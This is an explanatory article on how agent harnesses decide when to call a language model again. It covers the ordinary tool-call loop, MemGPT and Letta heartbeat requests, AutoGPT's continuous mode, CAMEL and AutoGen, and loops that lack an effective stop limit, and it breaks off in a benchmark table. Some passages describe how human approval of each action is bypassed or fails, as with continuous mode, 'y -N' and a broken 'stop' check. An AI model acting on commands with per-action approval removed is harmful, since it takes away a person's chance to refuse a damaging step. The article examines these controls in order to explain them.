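# Heartbeats, continuous modes and wake-up tools in language-model agents

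## How an agent program calls a language model again and again

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions requested in the model's output, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The model runs only while the program is calling it. Heartbeats, continuous modes and wake-up tools determine whether and when the program calls the model again, and what text the model receives. In some designs, a clock or the surrounding program determines all of this. In others, the model's output also affects these decisions, so an agent can keep working long after a person's last message.

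The smallest unit in every such design is the *inference call*, which is one run of the model on one prompt. The prompt is all the text that the model receives. Software splits this text into tokens (short pieces, each with a number), and the model generates new tokens one after another. The call ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its output or reaches a length limit. No part of the model runs between calls, so it does not track time or continue working on the problem.

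The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model. It builds each prompt, reads the output, carries out the requested actions and calls the model again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. De Macedo (2026) gives a stricter definition in *What makes a harness a harness*. He requires a harness to have a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the prompt, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without the loop, he points out, the system answers once and stops.

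An agent "continues" when a harness calls the model again, usually with a longer prompt. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes the interface through which programs reach the company's Claude models as stateless, meaning that the program sends the whole conversation with every request. An agent can therefore seem to remember what happened a minute ago because the harness has kept the transcript and sent it back. According to the guide, the earlier replies in that conversation need not have come from Claude, since a programmer may write them.

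*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows the same thing in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where each prompt within a turn normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The provider can store the computation for this unchanged beginning and reuse it, so the repetition is less wasteful than it sounds. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues from there.

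### The ordinary tool-call loop

A *tool call* is a piece of structured output that the harness reads as a request to run a named function with given arguments. The model only writes the request. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Most current agents handle tool calls with some version of this loop:

```
prompt = instructions + tool descriptions + user message
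repeat:
    output = call_model(prompt)
    prompt = prompt + output
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    result = run the tool that output names
    prompt = prompt + result
```

Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. A run with three inference calls might go as follows.

| Inference call | What the prompt contains | What the model produces | What the harness does next |
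|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request | A tool call to print the README file | Runs the command, appends the file's text, calls the model |
| 2 | All of that, plus the first tool call and the file's text | A tool call to write a new version with a diagram | Writes the file, appends a confirmation, calls the model |
| 3 | All of that, plus the second tool call and the confirmation | A sentence reporting that the diagram is in place | Shows the sentence and waits |

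If the command in the first row took ten minutes, the model would be idle throughout. The second call would start from the text in the prompt, which would show that time had passed only if the harness had included the time.

The three calls together make up one *turn*, which consists of all the inference calls between one trigger and the moment when control returns to the user or the harness waits. A *trigger* is whatever causes the harness to start a turn, such as a user's message, a timer or the end of a file upload. Bolin uses "turn" in this sense, and so does Joshi (2026) in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of the decisions that the builder of a harness has to make. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses "turn" for a single round trip between model and tools. Its example, a request to fix some failing tests, takes four turns by Anthropic's count and one by Bolin's. The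 `max_turns` setting described there therefore limits rounds of tool use, not the number of user messages. With a limit of two, the example would have stopped before the model edited any code.

Inference calls are easy to count in the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, each pass through the loop makes exactly one call to the model and leaves its own pair of log entries. Counting is harder when Anthropic runs tools such as web search on its own servers, because a second loop runs inside the first and one request from the harness can cover several rounds of searching and reading. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says that this inner loop stops after ten rounds by default and returns the unfinished work, which the harness must send back for the model to continue.

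A turn ends in a *yield* when the model's output does not request another call, and the model then stays idle until the next outside trigger. The term comes from *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early agent system with its own way of requesting another call. In the ordinary loop, any plain-text reply is a yield. More generally, the rule or judgement that ends a sequence of calls is its *stop condition*, and a harness usually has several. Joshi lists, among others, a normal finish, a Stop button, a step limit, a spending cap, a final failure and a safety stop.

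### A tool call is also a request to continue

In this loop, the harness checks only for a tool call, with no separate check for whether the model should run again. A tool call therefore both names an action and causes another inference call. A *continuation request* is output that a harness treats as a request for another inference call, now or later. In the ordinary loop, every tool call is an implicit continuation request.

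The model therefore cannot act and stop in the same output. In the README example, the work was complete once the harness had written the file, but the harness had to call the model a third time to get a reply without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, the tests pass in the third round, and the fourth consists of one sentence reporting that they passed. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same rule in its own harness as a choice the model makes in each call, with the loop ending when the model "elects to deliver rather than act."

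The extra call gives the model a chance to notice that a command has failed, since the model writes each tool call before it sees the result. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same loop to robots. It allows only one tool call per inference call because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict, so the model should see each outcome before it picks the next action.

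A model also cannot continue without acting, and this causes more trouble. If it replies with a plan and no tool call, the loop treats the plan as the final answer and ends the turn, however much work remains. GitHub's Copilot addresses this in its autopilot mode, which is meant for running without a person present. If the loop ends before the model has called a special tool that marks the task as complete, the program inserts a message telling the model to stop planning and start implementing, then restarts the loop.

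Some harnesses can end a run after a tool call without calling the model again. *Stop After Tool Call*, from the documentation of Agno, a framework for building agents, shows a setting that ends the run once a chosen tool has finished. The programmer chooses this setting before the run begins. MemGPT instead lets the model decide whether to continue, using a flag on each tool call.

### Four questions to ask of any design

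Agent programs differ in many details, but four questions bring out what matters for continuation:

1. What causes the next inference call?
2. Who sets its time?
3. Who writes its prompt?
4. Who can end the sequence?

In the ordinary loop, an outside trigger causes the first model call in a turn, and a tool call in the model's previous output causes each later one. Nobody really chooses when these later calls happen, because the harness calls the model as soon as the tool finishes. The gap is therefore as long as the tool takes.

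The prompt has a more mixed origin. The harness assembles it, but part of the text is the model's own earlier output, and part is tool results that the model influenced by choosing the tool and its arguments. The labels inside a prompt don't reliably show who wrote each part, so a model cannot infer from a "user" label alone that a person is there. Copilot's autopilot message reaches the model as a message from the user, although no user wrote it, and Codex also puts its description of the working folder under the user's role.

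Sources disagree, at least in wording, about what ends the sequence. GitHub calls its program "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. Letta, a company that makes agent software, writes that models still lack a built-in way to determine whether to continue, and that the architecture around them still has to do this. Both descriptions fit the loop above. The model's output either contains a tool call or doesn't, and the harness's code determines whether the loop then continues. By changing one line, a programmer could make the same output end the turn or prolong it. The model can therefore fairly be said to choose when to stop, but only under a rule that somebody else wrote and can override.

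A harness can cut a sequence short, as Joshi's own program does after about 100 steps. Anthropic's development kit by default caps neither the number of rounds nor the money spent, so the loop runs until the model produces a reply without a tool call. A limit can also fail because of a fault in the code. In one fault from Joshi's catalogue, a path through the code continues the loop without advancing the step counter, so the turn never reaches its limit.

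Whoever writes the prompt can also influence when the model stops, even in designs where the model nominally decides. Anthropic warns programmers not to place text directly after a tool result, because Claude then tends to follow the pattern of a user speaking after every tool use and ends its turn, sometimes with an empty reply. Sending a finished reply back unchanged does not restart the work. As a last resort, Anthropic suggests sending a new user message that asks the model to continue. Several mechanisms in later sections do something similar by design, on a larger scale.

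### Three meanings of "heartbeat"

The word "heartbeat" has an old meaning in computing and two newer ones in agent software.

In the older sense, a heartbeat is a signal that a computer process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A crashed process cannot report its own crash, so a monitor presumes that the process has crashed or lost its connection if no signal arrives within a set time. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this kind of heartbeat for AI agents. Each agent declares an interval, and a status server marks the agent as unreachable when a heartbeat is missing. The harness can send the signal while the model is idle, and its arrival does not trigger an inference call.

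Packer and colleagues used "heartbeat" in a different sense in MemGPT. There, the model can add `request_heartbeat=true` to a tool call, and the harness then calls the model again as soon as the tool has finished. These *heartbeat requests* have no regular interval, because the model includes one or leaves it out each time it calls a tool. If the model leaves it out, it yields.

The remaining sense, a *clock heartbeat*, is a turn that the harness starts at a set interval whether or not the model asked for one. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents one in the company's Hermes agent. A user types a command with an interval and an instruction, for example to check a deployment every ten minutes. Whenever the interval has passed and the agent is idle, the harness inserts the instruction as an ordinary user message to start a turn. The open-source agent OpenClaw does much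 the same, by default every 30 minutes.

A single system can contain more than one of these. MemGPT accepts heartbeat requests and also timed events on a regular schedule, which are effectively a clock heartbeat. A heartbeat request in the model's output makes the program call the model again immediately. A timed event triggers a call at an interval fixed beforehand by a person or a default setting, even if the model's last output indicated that the work was finished.

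## Asking for another call at once: heartbeat requests in MemGPT and Letta

When MemGPT appeared in October 2023, most language models accepted only short prompts. The standard version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens, which Packer and colleagues estimated at 140 chat messages. They borrowed a solution from operating systems, which handle more data than fits in a computer's working memory by moving pieces to and from the disk. In MemGPT, the prompt serves as working memory and a database serves as the disk, and the model moves text between them with tool calls.

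The model cannot use a stored fact until a search brings it into the prompt, and the search runs only after the inference call in which the model requested it has ended. Answering a question from the database therefore takes at least two calls, one to search and one to reply, and the model uses a heartbeat request to get the second.

### How a turn runs

Every turn in MemGPT begins with an *event*. An event can be a user message or a system message, such as a warning that the prompt is nearly full. It can also be a user action in the surrounding application, such as logging in, or a timer that runs on a regular schedule. The harness converts each event into plain text and adds it to the prompt, so a login reaches the model in the same form as a chat message.

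The model always responds with a tool call. Letta's *MemGPT agents (legacy)*, which documents the company's own version of the design, describes these agents as having no native chat mode. Even a reply to the user is a call to a tool named `send_message`, and anything the model writes outside that tool is a private monologue. PromptHub's *System instructions example for Letta (formerly MemGPT)* reproduces the model's standing instructions, which include the sentence "The user does not see anything else you do."

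The ordinary loop ends a turn when the model's output contains no tool call. This rule doesn't work in MemGPT, where the model also sends its final reply through a tool call, so an argument in the tool call indicates whether the turn should continue. According to Letta's *Heartbeats (legacy)*, the software automatically adds a `request_heartbeat` parameter to every tool, with a default of false.

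The control flow then looks roughly like this:

```
when an event arrives:
    prompt = prompt + event as text
    repeat:
        output = call_model(prompt)
        result = run the tool that output names
        prompt = prompt + result
        if request_heartbeat is true, or the tool failed:
            prompt = prompt + system message about the heartbeat
        else:
            stop and wait for the next event
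```

The system message that follows a heartbeat request acknowledges it. The request cannot specify a delay. If the flag is false or missing, the model yields, even if its last tool call was clearly one step in a longer job.

The flag lets a model act and stop in the same output, which the ordinary loop does not allow. For example, in one of the paper's sample conversations, a user says he likes Formula 1 for the speed, and the harness then sends a warning that it will soon trim the conversation history. The model saves a note about the user's taste for fast activities and has nothing to add, so it can leave out the flag and end the turn after a single inference call.

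In another sample, the user says that his mother baked him a birthday cake. The model saves the date and the kind of cake, then sends birthday wishes. Under the rules above, the first tool call needs `request_heartbeat=true`, or the model would save the details without sending the wishes.

In both cases the model writes the flag before the tool runs, so it has to predict whether it will need to see the result. If it wrongly predicts that it won't, it can't correct the mistake until an outside event triggers another call.

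### A nested lookup, call by call

The paper's clearest example of a chain is a lookup among pairs of long random identifiers. Each pair has a key and a value, and the value may be the key of another pair. The user gives a starting key and asks for the value at the end of the chain. The pairs are in the database, and searching for an identifier returns every pair that contains it.

The paper's illustration shows only the searches and their results. The flags below follow from the rules just described, and the identifiers are shortened.

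| Inference call | Tool call | `request_heartbeat` | Result | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for 831…ea5 | true | One pair: 831…ea5 → 5b8…4c3 | Calls the model again |
| 2 | Search for 5b8…4c3 | true | Two pairs: the one above, and 5b8…4c3 → f37…617 | Calls the model again |
| 3 | Search for f37…617 | true | One pair: 5b8…4c3 → f37…617 | Calls the model again |
| 4 | `send_message` with f37…617 | not set | The user sees the answer | Waits for the next event |

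The model has the right identifier, f37…617, after the second search, but it needs the third to confirm that the chain ends there. That search finds only the pair in which f37…617 is the value, so the identifier is not also a key.

Suppose the model leaves out the flag in the second call. The harness runs the search and the database returns the pair the model needs, but the harness does not call the model to read it. The user sees no error message, because nothing failed, and not even a partial answer, because the model has not used `send_message`. The agent therefore looks the same as one that is still searching.

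Only another event can restart the work. If the user writes "Any luck?", the harness calls the model, which may read the earlier exchange correctly and carry on with the third search. A timed event could also restart it.

Letta's development environment puts an indicator beside every tool call that carries a heartbeat request, so a developer can see where the chain broke more easily than the user can. This is one advantage of an explicit flag over the ordinary loop, where a log shows that the model called a tool but not whether it needed to see the result.

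A similar mistake would mislead the user more. If the model sent "Let me look that up" without requesting a heartbeat, the user would wait for a search that had not started.

### Heartbeats the model did not request

If a model leaves the flag false and the tool call fails, it would never receive the error. Letta's software automatically generates a heartbeat whenever a tool call fails at runtime, which gives the model another inference call in which it can correct the arguments or try something else.

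The harness triggers this call regardless of how the model sets the flag. A tool that fails every time would therefore keep a turn going for as long as the model kept calling it, even if the model set the flag to false on each attempt. The turn would end once the model called a tool that worked, such as `send_message`, without asking for another call.

The safeguard covers only errors. A search that runs correctly but returns nothing, or only irrelevant documents, does not count as an error. If the flag was false, the model never sees those results during that turn. The ordinary loop avoids this problem by showing the model the result of every tool call.

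Timed events also trigger calls that the model did not request. The instructions on PromptHub explain these events to the model by comparing it with a human. "Unlike a human, your brain is not continuously thinking," they say, and add that it runs in short bursts. According to the instructions, older systems ran only when a user wrote to them, while the new one also runs at regular intervals, to imitate a person who goes on thinking between conversations. The instructions then introduce requested heartbeats as a separate way to chain tool calls before the thinking stops again.

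A model cannot verify any of this, because it would receive the same description whether the harness's timer was working or switched off.

Users of the early command-line version of MemGPT could also send the agent a heartbeat system message with the `/heartbeat` command. By default, the agent wrote the first message of a conversation. In MemGPT, "heartbeat" could therefore mean a call requested by the model, triggered by a failed tool call, scheduled by a timer or ordered by a user.

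Early versions also included a tool called `pause_heartbeats`. A copy of Letta's introductory page from November 2024, held by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists it among a new agent's eight default tools. *Building agents with memory*, a video lesson from the makers of MemGPT, describes its purpose in passing as "pausing heartbeats to stop the agent loop."

Taken literally, that description would make the tool redundant, because a model can end a chain of requested calls by leaving out the flag. The distinction in the system instructions suggests that the tool was meant to hold off the timed heartbeats, which arrive whether or not the model requests them. If that reading is right, `pause_heartbeats` let the model stop the timed heartbeats for a while, but not choose when its next call would come.

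### What the 2023 tests measured

Packer and colleagues tested nested lookups with 140 pairs, which took up about 8,000 tokens and so just fitted into GPT-4's prompt. They varied the depth of the chain from zero nesting levels, where the first value is already the answer, to four. They also shuffled the positions of the pairs into 30 different orderings, because language models tend to find information more easily in some parts of a prompt than in others. (The paper's counting is a little loose. It equates four levels with four lookups, although a chain with zero levels already takes one.)

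Without MemGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the pairs directly in their prompts. Both did well when there was no nesting. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped to zero at the first nesting level, mostly because it returned the first value without following it further. GPT-4's accuracy reached zero later, by the fourth level. It often followed the chain partway and then answered with a value from an earlier level. MemGPT's accuracy did not fall as the chains grew longer.

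In a later round that added GPT-4 Turbo, MemGPT was the only approach that consistently completed the task beyond two levels. MemGPT did worse with GPT-4 Turbo than with the older GPT-4, although GPT-4 Turbo did better when the two models were tested without MemGPT.

These results are from 2023. Current models reason at length before they answer and should have little trouble with a lookup of a few steps in a prompt of this size. The comparison still shows how splitting up a task can help. The unaided models had all the pairs in their prompt, so missing information cannot explain their failure. They had to follow the whole chain within one answer, whereas MemGPT had to get only one step right in each call and could read the result before taking the next.

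That is some evidence for repeated calls, but little evidence about the heartbeat flag. MemGPT differed from the unaided models in its database, search tool, instructions and repeated calls. The persona that Packer and colleagues wrote for the nested task even included an instruction not to stop searching. A test of the flag would change only the rule for continuing, for example by comparing `request_heartbeat` with a loop that calls the model again after every tool call.

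Another of their tests shows how much the other ingredients can matter. The agent had to answer a question about an earlier conversation. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 without MemGPT got 63.0 percent right when given a summary of all five past conversations. With the most recent conversation in full and a summary of the other four, it got 79.2 percent. MemGPT, which could search all five, got 82.4 percent. Putting more of the conversation in the prompt therefore closed most of the gap between the lowest and highest scores without any loop.

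In one experiment, Packer and colleagues removed different kinds of memory from the system but did not change the control flow. The agent had to open a conversation with a greeting that drew on what it knew about the user, and the score measured how closely the greeting matched facts from the user's profile. It scored 0.817 with both its notes in the prompt and its searchable history, 0.820 with the notes alone and 0.749 with the history alone. Adding the history to the notes did not raise the score because the agent generally did not search the history before writing the greeting, though it could have searched first and requested a heartbeat.

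The agent also gave up too soon in a test of document search, where it had to answer factual questions from a large collection of Wikipedia passages. Search results arrived a page at a time, and the passage with the answer often ranked below the first dozen, sometimes far below. MemGPT could in principle keep requesting pages until it reached the right one, but it often looked through a few pages of irrelevant results and then asked the user to help narrow the search. No user was there to answer, and these questions counted as failures.

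This failure comes from the model's judgement about when to stop searching, not from the flag's default. Asking the user for help is a deliberate choice, and in the ordinary loop the same question, written as plain text, would also end the turn. Packer and colleagues expected that better instructions would make the model less likely to hand control back and more likely to read all the results.

MemGPT also needs a model that writes tool calls reliably, because the model's actions, replies and requests to continue all depend on them. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in its tool calls, but GPT-3.5 consistently produced incorrect ones, and popular variants of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, called tools that did not exist.

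### Stopping by default, continuing by default

Letta contrasts MemGPT's default with that of ReAct, an earlier agent design whose loop continues unless the model writes a marker to end it. A MemGPT agent stops unless its output includes a request to continue. Both designs allow turns of any length if the model marks every step correctly, so the default matters when the model makes a mistake.

A small error rate that hardly matters in conversation becomes a serious obstacle in long jobs. Suppose a model omits a needed heartbeat request with probability *p* at each step, independently of the other steps. A chain that needs *n* requests then finishes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2 percent, the nested lookup above, which needs three requests, would finish about 94 percent of the time, and a job that needs 50 would finish about 36 percent of the time.

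In a loop that continues by default, by contrast, the harness calls the model again if it omits the stop marker, so the model has another chance to write it. With the same 2 percent rate of omission, this adds about one extra call every 50 turns on average. But if the omissions are not independent, for instance because the model uses the wrong method to finish, it may repeat the mistake over many calls, and the operator pays for each one.

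MemGPT's default of stopping made sense for its original use. It was intended for companions and personal assistants, and the user in a conversation is usually there to write again if the agent falls silent. The default also means that a confused agent does little on its own. But on a long task with nobody watching, an agent that stops could sit idle for hours.

### Letta's 2025 redesign

In 2025 Letta introduced a new agent design, `letta_v1_agent`, which has neither heartbeat requests nor `send_message`. Letta's main reason was that the models had changed. In 2023, models had little training in working step by step, so the harness had to make them do it. Each tool call in a MemGPT agent included a field called `thinking`, in which the model wrote its reasoning, and the instructions on PromptHub limited this monologue to 50 words. If the model needed to reason further, it could request another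 call. Letta's older documentation describes the heartbeat as a way to let the model "think" again.

By 2025, developers were training models to reason before acting, to call several tools in a row and to end the sequence themselves. Letta argues that a harness should match the patterns a model was trained on. A special flag on every tool and a rule that plain text does not reach the user are conventions that the model has to learn from its prompt, and they conflict with the behavior it learned in training.

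The two removals belong together because once the model can reply in plain text, the absence of a tool call again marks the end of a turn, and the harness no longer needs a separate flag. The result is the ordinary loop with MemGPT's memory added. The default instructions in Letta's *Architecture migration guide* tell the model to make another tool call to continue, or to finish its reply without one to yield.

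| | MemGPT-style agent | Letta's 2025 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the user | A call to `send_message` | Plain text |
| Plain text without a tool call | Private monologue | The reply, which ends the turn |
| Tool call with nothing added | Ends the turn, unless the tool fails | Leads to another inference call |
| Stopping after an action | Leave out the flag | Write a reply in one more call |

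Letta reports significantly better performance with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its announcement gives no scores. Even with scores, it would be hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because the redesign changed the flag, the replies, the system instructions and the handling of reasoning together. Letta considers it unclear whether built-in reasoning outperforms prompted reasoning.

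The harness can also work with shorter system instructions and use the reasoning features that model providers now offer. It also accepts models that cannot call tools. These models can chat, but under the new rule they cannot trigger another inference call, so each of their turns consists of only one.

Letta also lists drawbacks of the new design. Models without built-in reasoning no longer produce any visible reasoning, and developers cannot edit built-in reasoning or transfer it from one provider's model to another's. In the older design, developers could also set *tool rules*, which force tool calls to follow a particular pattern. Since a reply is no longer a tool call, they cannot use such a rule to require the agent to send a message after a certain tool.

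The last loss concerns running without a user. In its release notes, Letta warns that agents "won't independently trigger repeated execution" without heartbeats, and advises developers who need periodic work to arrange their own prompting or scheduling. This wording conflates immediate follow-up calls with scheduled ones. The heartbeat flag only ever produced an immediate call, and the new agent can still chain tool calls without it. For periodic work, developers have to supply a timer and explain it to the model, since the new instructions no longer describe an agent that wakes at intervals. Letta later added a wake-up tool to its coding agent, Letta Code.

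If an existing agent's recent history contains calls to `send_message`, the developer has to clear that history before moving the agent to the new design. The agent keeps its long-term memory but loses the latest messages. Letta advises developers not to migrate if their agents work well or their software depends on heartbeats.

The migration guide also warns that agents may make too many tool calls or loop forever, possibly because they are trying to reproduce the old heartbeat behaviour. A model could previously finish by calling a tool without the flag, but the same call now triggers another inference call, so a model that keeps trying to finish that way prolongs the turn. Letta suggests rewriting the system instructions to make clear when to stop. The company says an understanding of the loop is now built into the models, but its default instructions still explain how to continue and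 how to yield.

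## Continuous mode: calling the model until something stops it

A MemGPT agent stops unless it requests another call to the model. Other early agents continued by default, with a harness that called the model again after every step until the model wrote a specific finishing command, a counter reached its limit or a person stepped in. The best known was AutoGPT, which had a setting called *continuous mode* that let users turn off approval of individual actions. Despite its name, the setting only removed this approval step; the program called the model repeatedly with or without it.

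*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier and simpler loop of this type, which prompts a model to alternate between short written thoughts and actions. To answer questions from Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. After each search or lookup, the harness added the result to the prompt and called the model again. Unlike in the ordinary loop, the model had to take an action, finishing, in order to stop.

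The harness also stopped after seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, and after five on FEVER, which consists of claims to check. Yao and colleagues found that more steps did not improve the results. Among runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84 percent on HotpotQA took all seven steps, and 1.33 percent on FEVER took all five. The model often got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

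The limit was also useful as a signal to switch methods. When ReAct ran out of steps, one version of the system sampled 21 answers that the model reasoned out without tools and took the most common one. This raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 27.4 to 35.1 percent, slightly above the 33.4 percent from using the 21 samples alone.

### AutoGPT's approval prompt

AutoGPT, then spelled Auto-GPT, was an open-source program that attracted sudden attention in 2023. The user gave the agent a name, a description and some goals, and the program then called the model in a loop. Its source code from that year, simplified, works like this:

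```
passes = 0
approved = 0
repeat:
    passes = passes + 1
    if continuous mode is on, a limit is set, and passes > limit:
        stop
    output = call_model(instructions + memory + history + closing prompt)
    command = the command named in output
    if continuous mode is off and approved is 0:
        show command and wait for the user to type something
            "y"         : go on
            "y -N"      : approved = N
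            "n"         : stop
            other text  : drop command and keep the text as feedback
    result = run command, or record the error or the feedback
    if a command ran and approved > 0:
        approved = approved - 1
    history = history + result
```

The closing prompt was the same on every pass. It told the model to determine which command to use next and to answer in the required format. According to a comment in the code, it came last because the memory and old messages in the middle of the prompt could distract the model from its immediate job of choosing a command.

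The model's output contained its reasoning and one command with arguments, such as a web search or a file write. The program displayed the command and waited. If the user typed `y`, it ran the command and called the model again. If the user typed a comment, such as "use the official site instead", it added the comment to the history and called the model again without running the command. The program ended only if the user typed `n`.

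With `y -N`, the user could approve N commands at once, including the one on the screen, so `y -5` approved that command and the next four. The user approved those four without knowing what they would be, because the model had not yet written them.

The program also stored a "Human Feedback" line in memory with every command. After `y -5`, it stored the same line five times, although the person had typed only once. A model that later read this memory could easily have treated the single approval as five.

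### What continuous mode removed

Continuous mode skipped the approval step, the block in the code above that shows the command and waits. The program still printed each command but ran it immediately. It called the model at the same point in the loop and ended each prompt with the same closing text as it did when approval was required.

The `--continuous-limit` option, which applied only in continuous mode, limited the number of passes through the loop. It did not limit running time or spending. Each pass normally consisted of one inference call and one command, but a pass that produced only an error also counted. The program checked the limit at the start of each pass, before calling the model, so when the limit ended a run, the model never saw the result of the last command.

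The model could end the run with a command called `task_complete`, which shut down the whole program, according to AutoGPT's command-execution code. With approval on, this command needed the user's consent, just as a web search did, so the model could only propose to finish. The user could type a comment instead of `y` to keep it working.

Suppose a user wants the opening hours of three museums in a text file. This invented run assumes that the model makes no mistakes:

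| Inference call | Command the model writes | Approval each time | `y -5` at the first prompt | Continuous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the web for the museums | User types `y` | User types `y -5`, command runs, four approvals remain | Runs at once |
| 2 | Open the first museum's site | User types `y` | Runs at once, three remain | Runs at once |
| 3 | Open the second site | User types `y` | Runs at once, two remain | Runs at once |
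| 4 | Open the third site | User types `y` | Runs at once, one remains | Runs at once |
| 5 | Write the hours to a file | User types `y` | Runs at once, none remain | Runs at once |
| 6 | `task_complete` | User types `y`, program quits | User types `y`, program quits | Program quits at once |

All three runs contain the same six inference calls and the same six commands, but the program waits for a person six times in one, twice in another and never in the third. With a continuous limit of five, the third run would end after the model had written the file but before it could declare the task complete. With a limit of four, it would end with all three sites opened but nothing saved.

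The settings matter more when the model makes a mistake. If its fifth command would overwrite a file the user needs, a user who approves each command can read the file name first and refuse. Under `y -5` or continuous mode, the name appears on the screen as the program overwrites the file. If the model starts another search in the sixth call instead of finishing, single-command approval and `y -5` both let the user type `n`. In continuous mode, the search runs and the program calls the model a seventh time.

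AutoGPT's developers marked continuous mode with a skull in the user guide and did not recommend using it. They warned that it "may cause your AI to run forever" or take actions the user would not normally authorize. The continuous limit prevented endless runs but not harmful commands, which could come on the first pass. The developers also told users to press Ctrl+C to stop the program, which required someone to be watching.

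### The model could ask only to finish

AutoGPT called the model again after every response unless the model wrote `task_complete`, or the person or the limit ended the run. It had no equivalent of a continuation request. If the model wrote the command `do_nothing`, the program returned the text "No action performed." and called the model again. If the model left out the command or named one that did not exist, the program returned an error message and then made the next call.

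Continuous mode removed the step in which a person approved each action, and with it the regular opportunity to type `n`. It gave the model no new way to ask for calls, but it did give the model some control over stopping, since `task_complete` now took effect without anyone's consent.

A few commands did trigger additional inference calls. With `start_agent`, for example, the model could create a helper agent, give it its own task and receive its reply. But the command was also available with approval on, and it didn't affect whether the main loop continued.

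If an agent in continuous mode runs all night, we can infer that the model did not successfully use `task_complete` during that time, but not that it output requests to continue. An agent that wrote `do_nothing` a thousand times would produce an equally long log.

Other programmers copied the loop, and small errors in a copy could leave the model as the only participant able to stop it. LangChain, a library for building agents, included a remake of AutoGPT that ran without human feedback by default. Its code had a comment about stopping at the continuous limit and a counter that went up on each pass, but it never compared the counter with a limit. If the programmer switched feedback on, the program asked for it only after running the command. Typing "stop" was supposed to end the loop, but the program added a line break in front of the input before checking it, so the word never matched.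 The program then saved the word to the agent's memory as a comment and continued the loop.

Such faults still occur. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches the source code of agents for loops without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 projects. It flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model for as long as the model's output contained tool calls, with no cap on the number of calls or the time. The loop would usually end when the output contained no tool calls, but Hou and colleagues do not count this as a firm limit, since a user, or a document that the agent reads, could influence the output.

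The 47 projects are about 0.7 percent of the total. This is probably an underestimate of the problem, because the tool finds only faults visible in the code and misses agents that make no progress for reasons that appear only when they run.

### A scripted reply in place of the user

AutoGPT repeated one fixed prompt. Two other systems from 2023 kept the conversation format but had software write the user's messages, so each assistant message got a reply and each reply triggered another inference call.

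In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two language models prompt each other. A person supplied an idea, such as a trading program, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One copy of GPT-3.5 played the trader and gave instructions, and another played the programmer and carried them out. People wrote prompts only at the start. The programmer's prompt required it to end each solution with the words "Next request."

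The model in the user's role was supposed to write a fixed end-of-task marker, and nothing else, when the job was complete. The models had no other way to end the conversation, so without the marker they could go on thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely. Li and colleagues observed such exchanges even with this rule in place, and in some of them the agents wrote that they were stuck in a loop. The loop continued because the harness passed those messages on too and called the other model to reply.

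The harness therefore also ended a conversation if the "user" gave no instructions for three rounds, if the assistant began giving instructions itself, if either side reached its token limit, or after 40 messages. The cap on messages kept costs down. Each call includes the whole conversation so far, so every round in a loop of thanks costs more than the last. If all messages are equally long, a conversation of *n* messages requires the models to process about *n*(*n* − 1)/2 earlier ones, which is 780 for 40 messages and 3,160 for 80.

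*AutoGen*, a framework from Microsoft Research and several universities, could replace the user with an ordinary program. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe agents that automatically replied to every message unless a termination condition was met. When the assistant sent a message, the program standing in for the user first gave a real person the chance to answer. If nobody typed anything, the program ran any code in the message and sent back the output.

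The stand-in could reply even if there was no code to run. Microsoft's reference page for these agents, *autogen.agentchat.conversable_agent*, lists an empty message as the default reply when neither code nor a language model has produced one. The assistant could therefore write a complete plain-text answer, which would have ended the turn in the ordinary loop, but receive a blank message from the "user" and have to respond again.

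The assistant was instructed to end the exchange by writing "TERMINATE" when all tasks were complete, and the programmer could also cap the number of automatic replies. Microsoft's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* demonstrates the method with two agents playing comedians. The programmer sets "good bye" as the stop phrase, and the harness ends the conversation as soon as either agent writes it. *CAMEL* had no such rule, so its agents answered a goodbye like any other message. The rule checks only for the phrase, so it would also end the conversation if a comedian used "good bye" in the middle of a joke.

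AutoGen's FAQ describes the same failure as *CAMEL*, under the name "gratitude loop". Agents using GPT-3.5 often finished a task and then kept congratulating and thanking each other. The entry attributes this to the model and notes that GPT-4 did not forget its instructions. That explains the missing stop word, but the conversation continued endlessly because the agents replied to each other automatically.

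### How well the early loops worked

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested AutoGPT-style agents on two simulated tasks. In WebShop, the agent had to buy a product that matched a description, with at most 20 steps for each of 50 descriptions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, it had up to 35 steps to do a chore such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop, in each of 134 games. The figures are percentages of all tasks:

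| Model in the loop | WebShop: bought something | WebShop: bought the right product | ALFWorld: completed the game | ALFWorld: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.0 | 24.0 | 58.2 | 48.5 |
| Claude (2023 version) | 96.0 | 14.0 | 79.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.0 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 7.5 |

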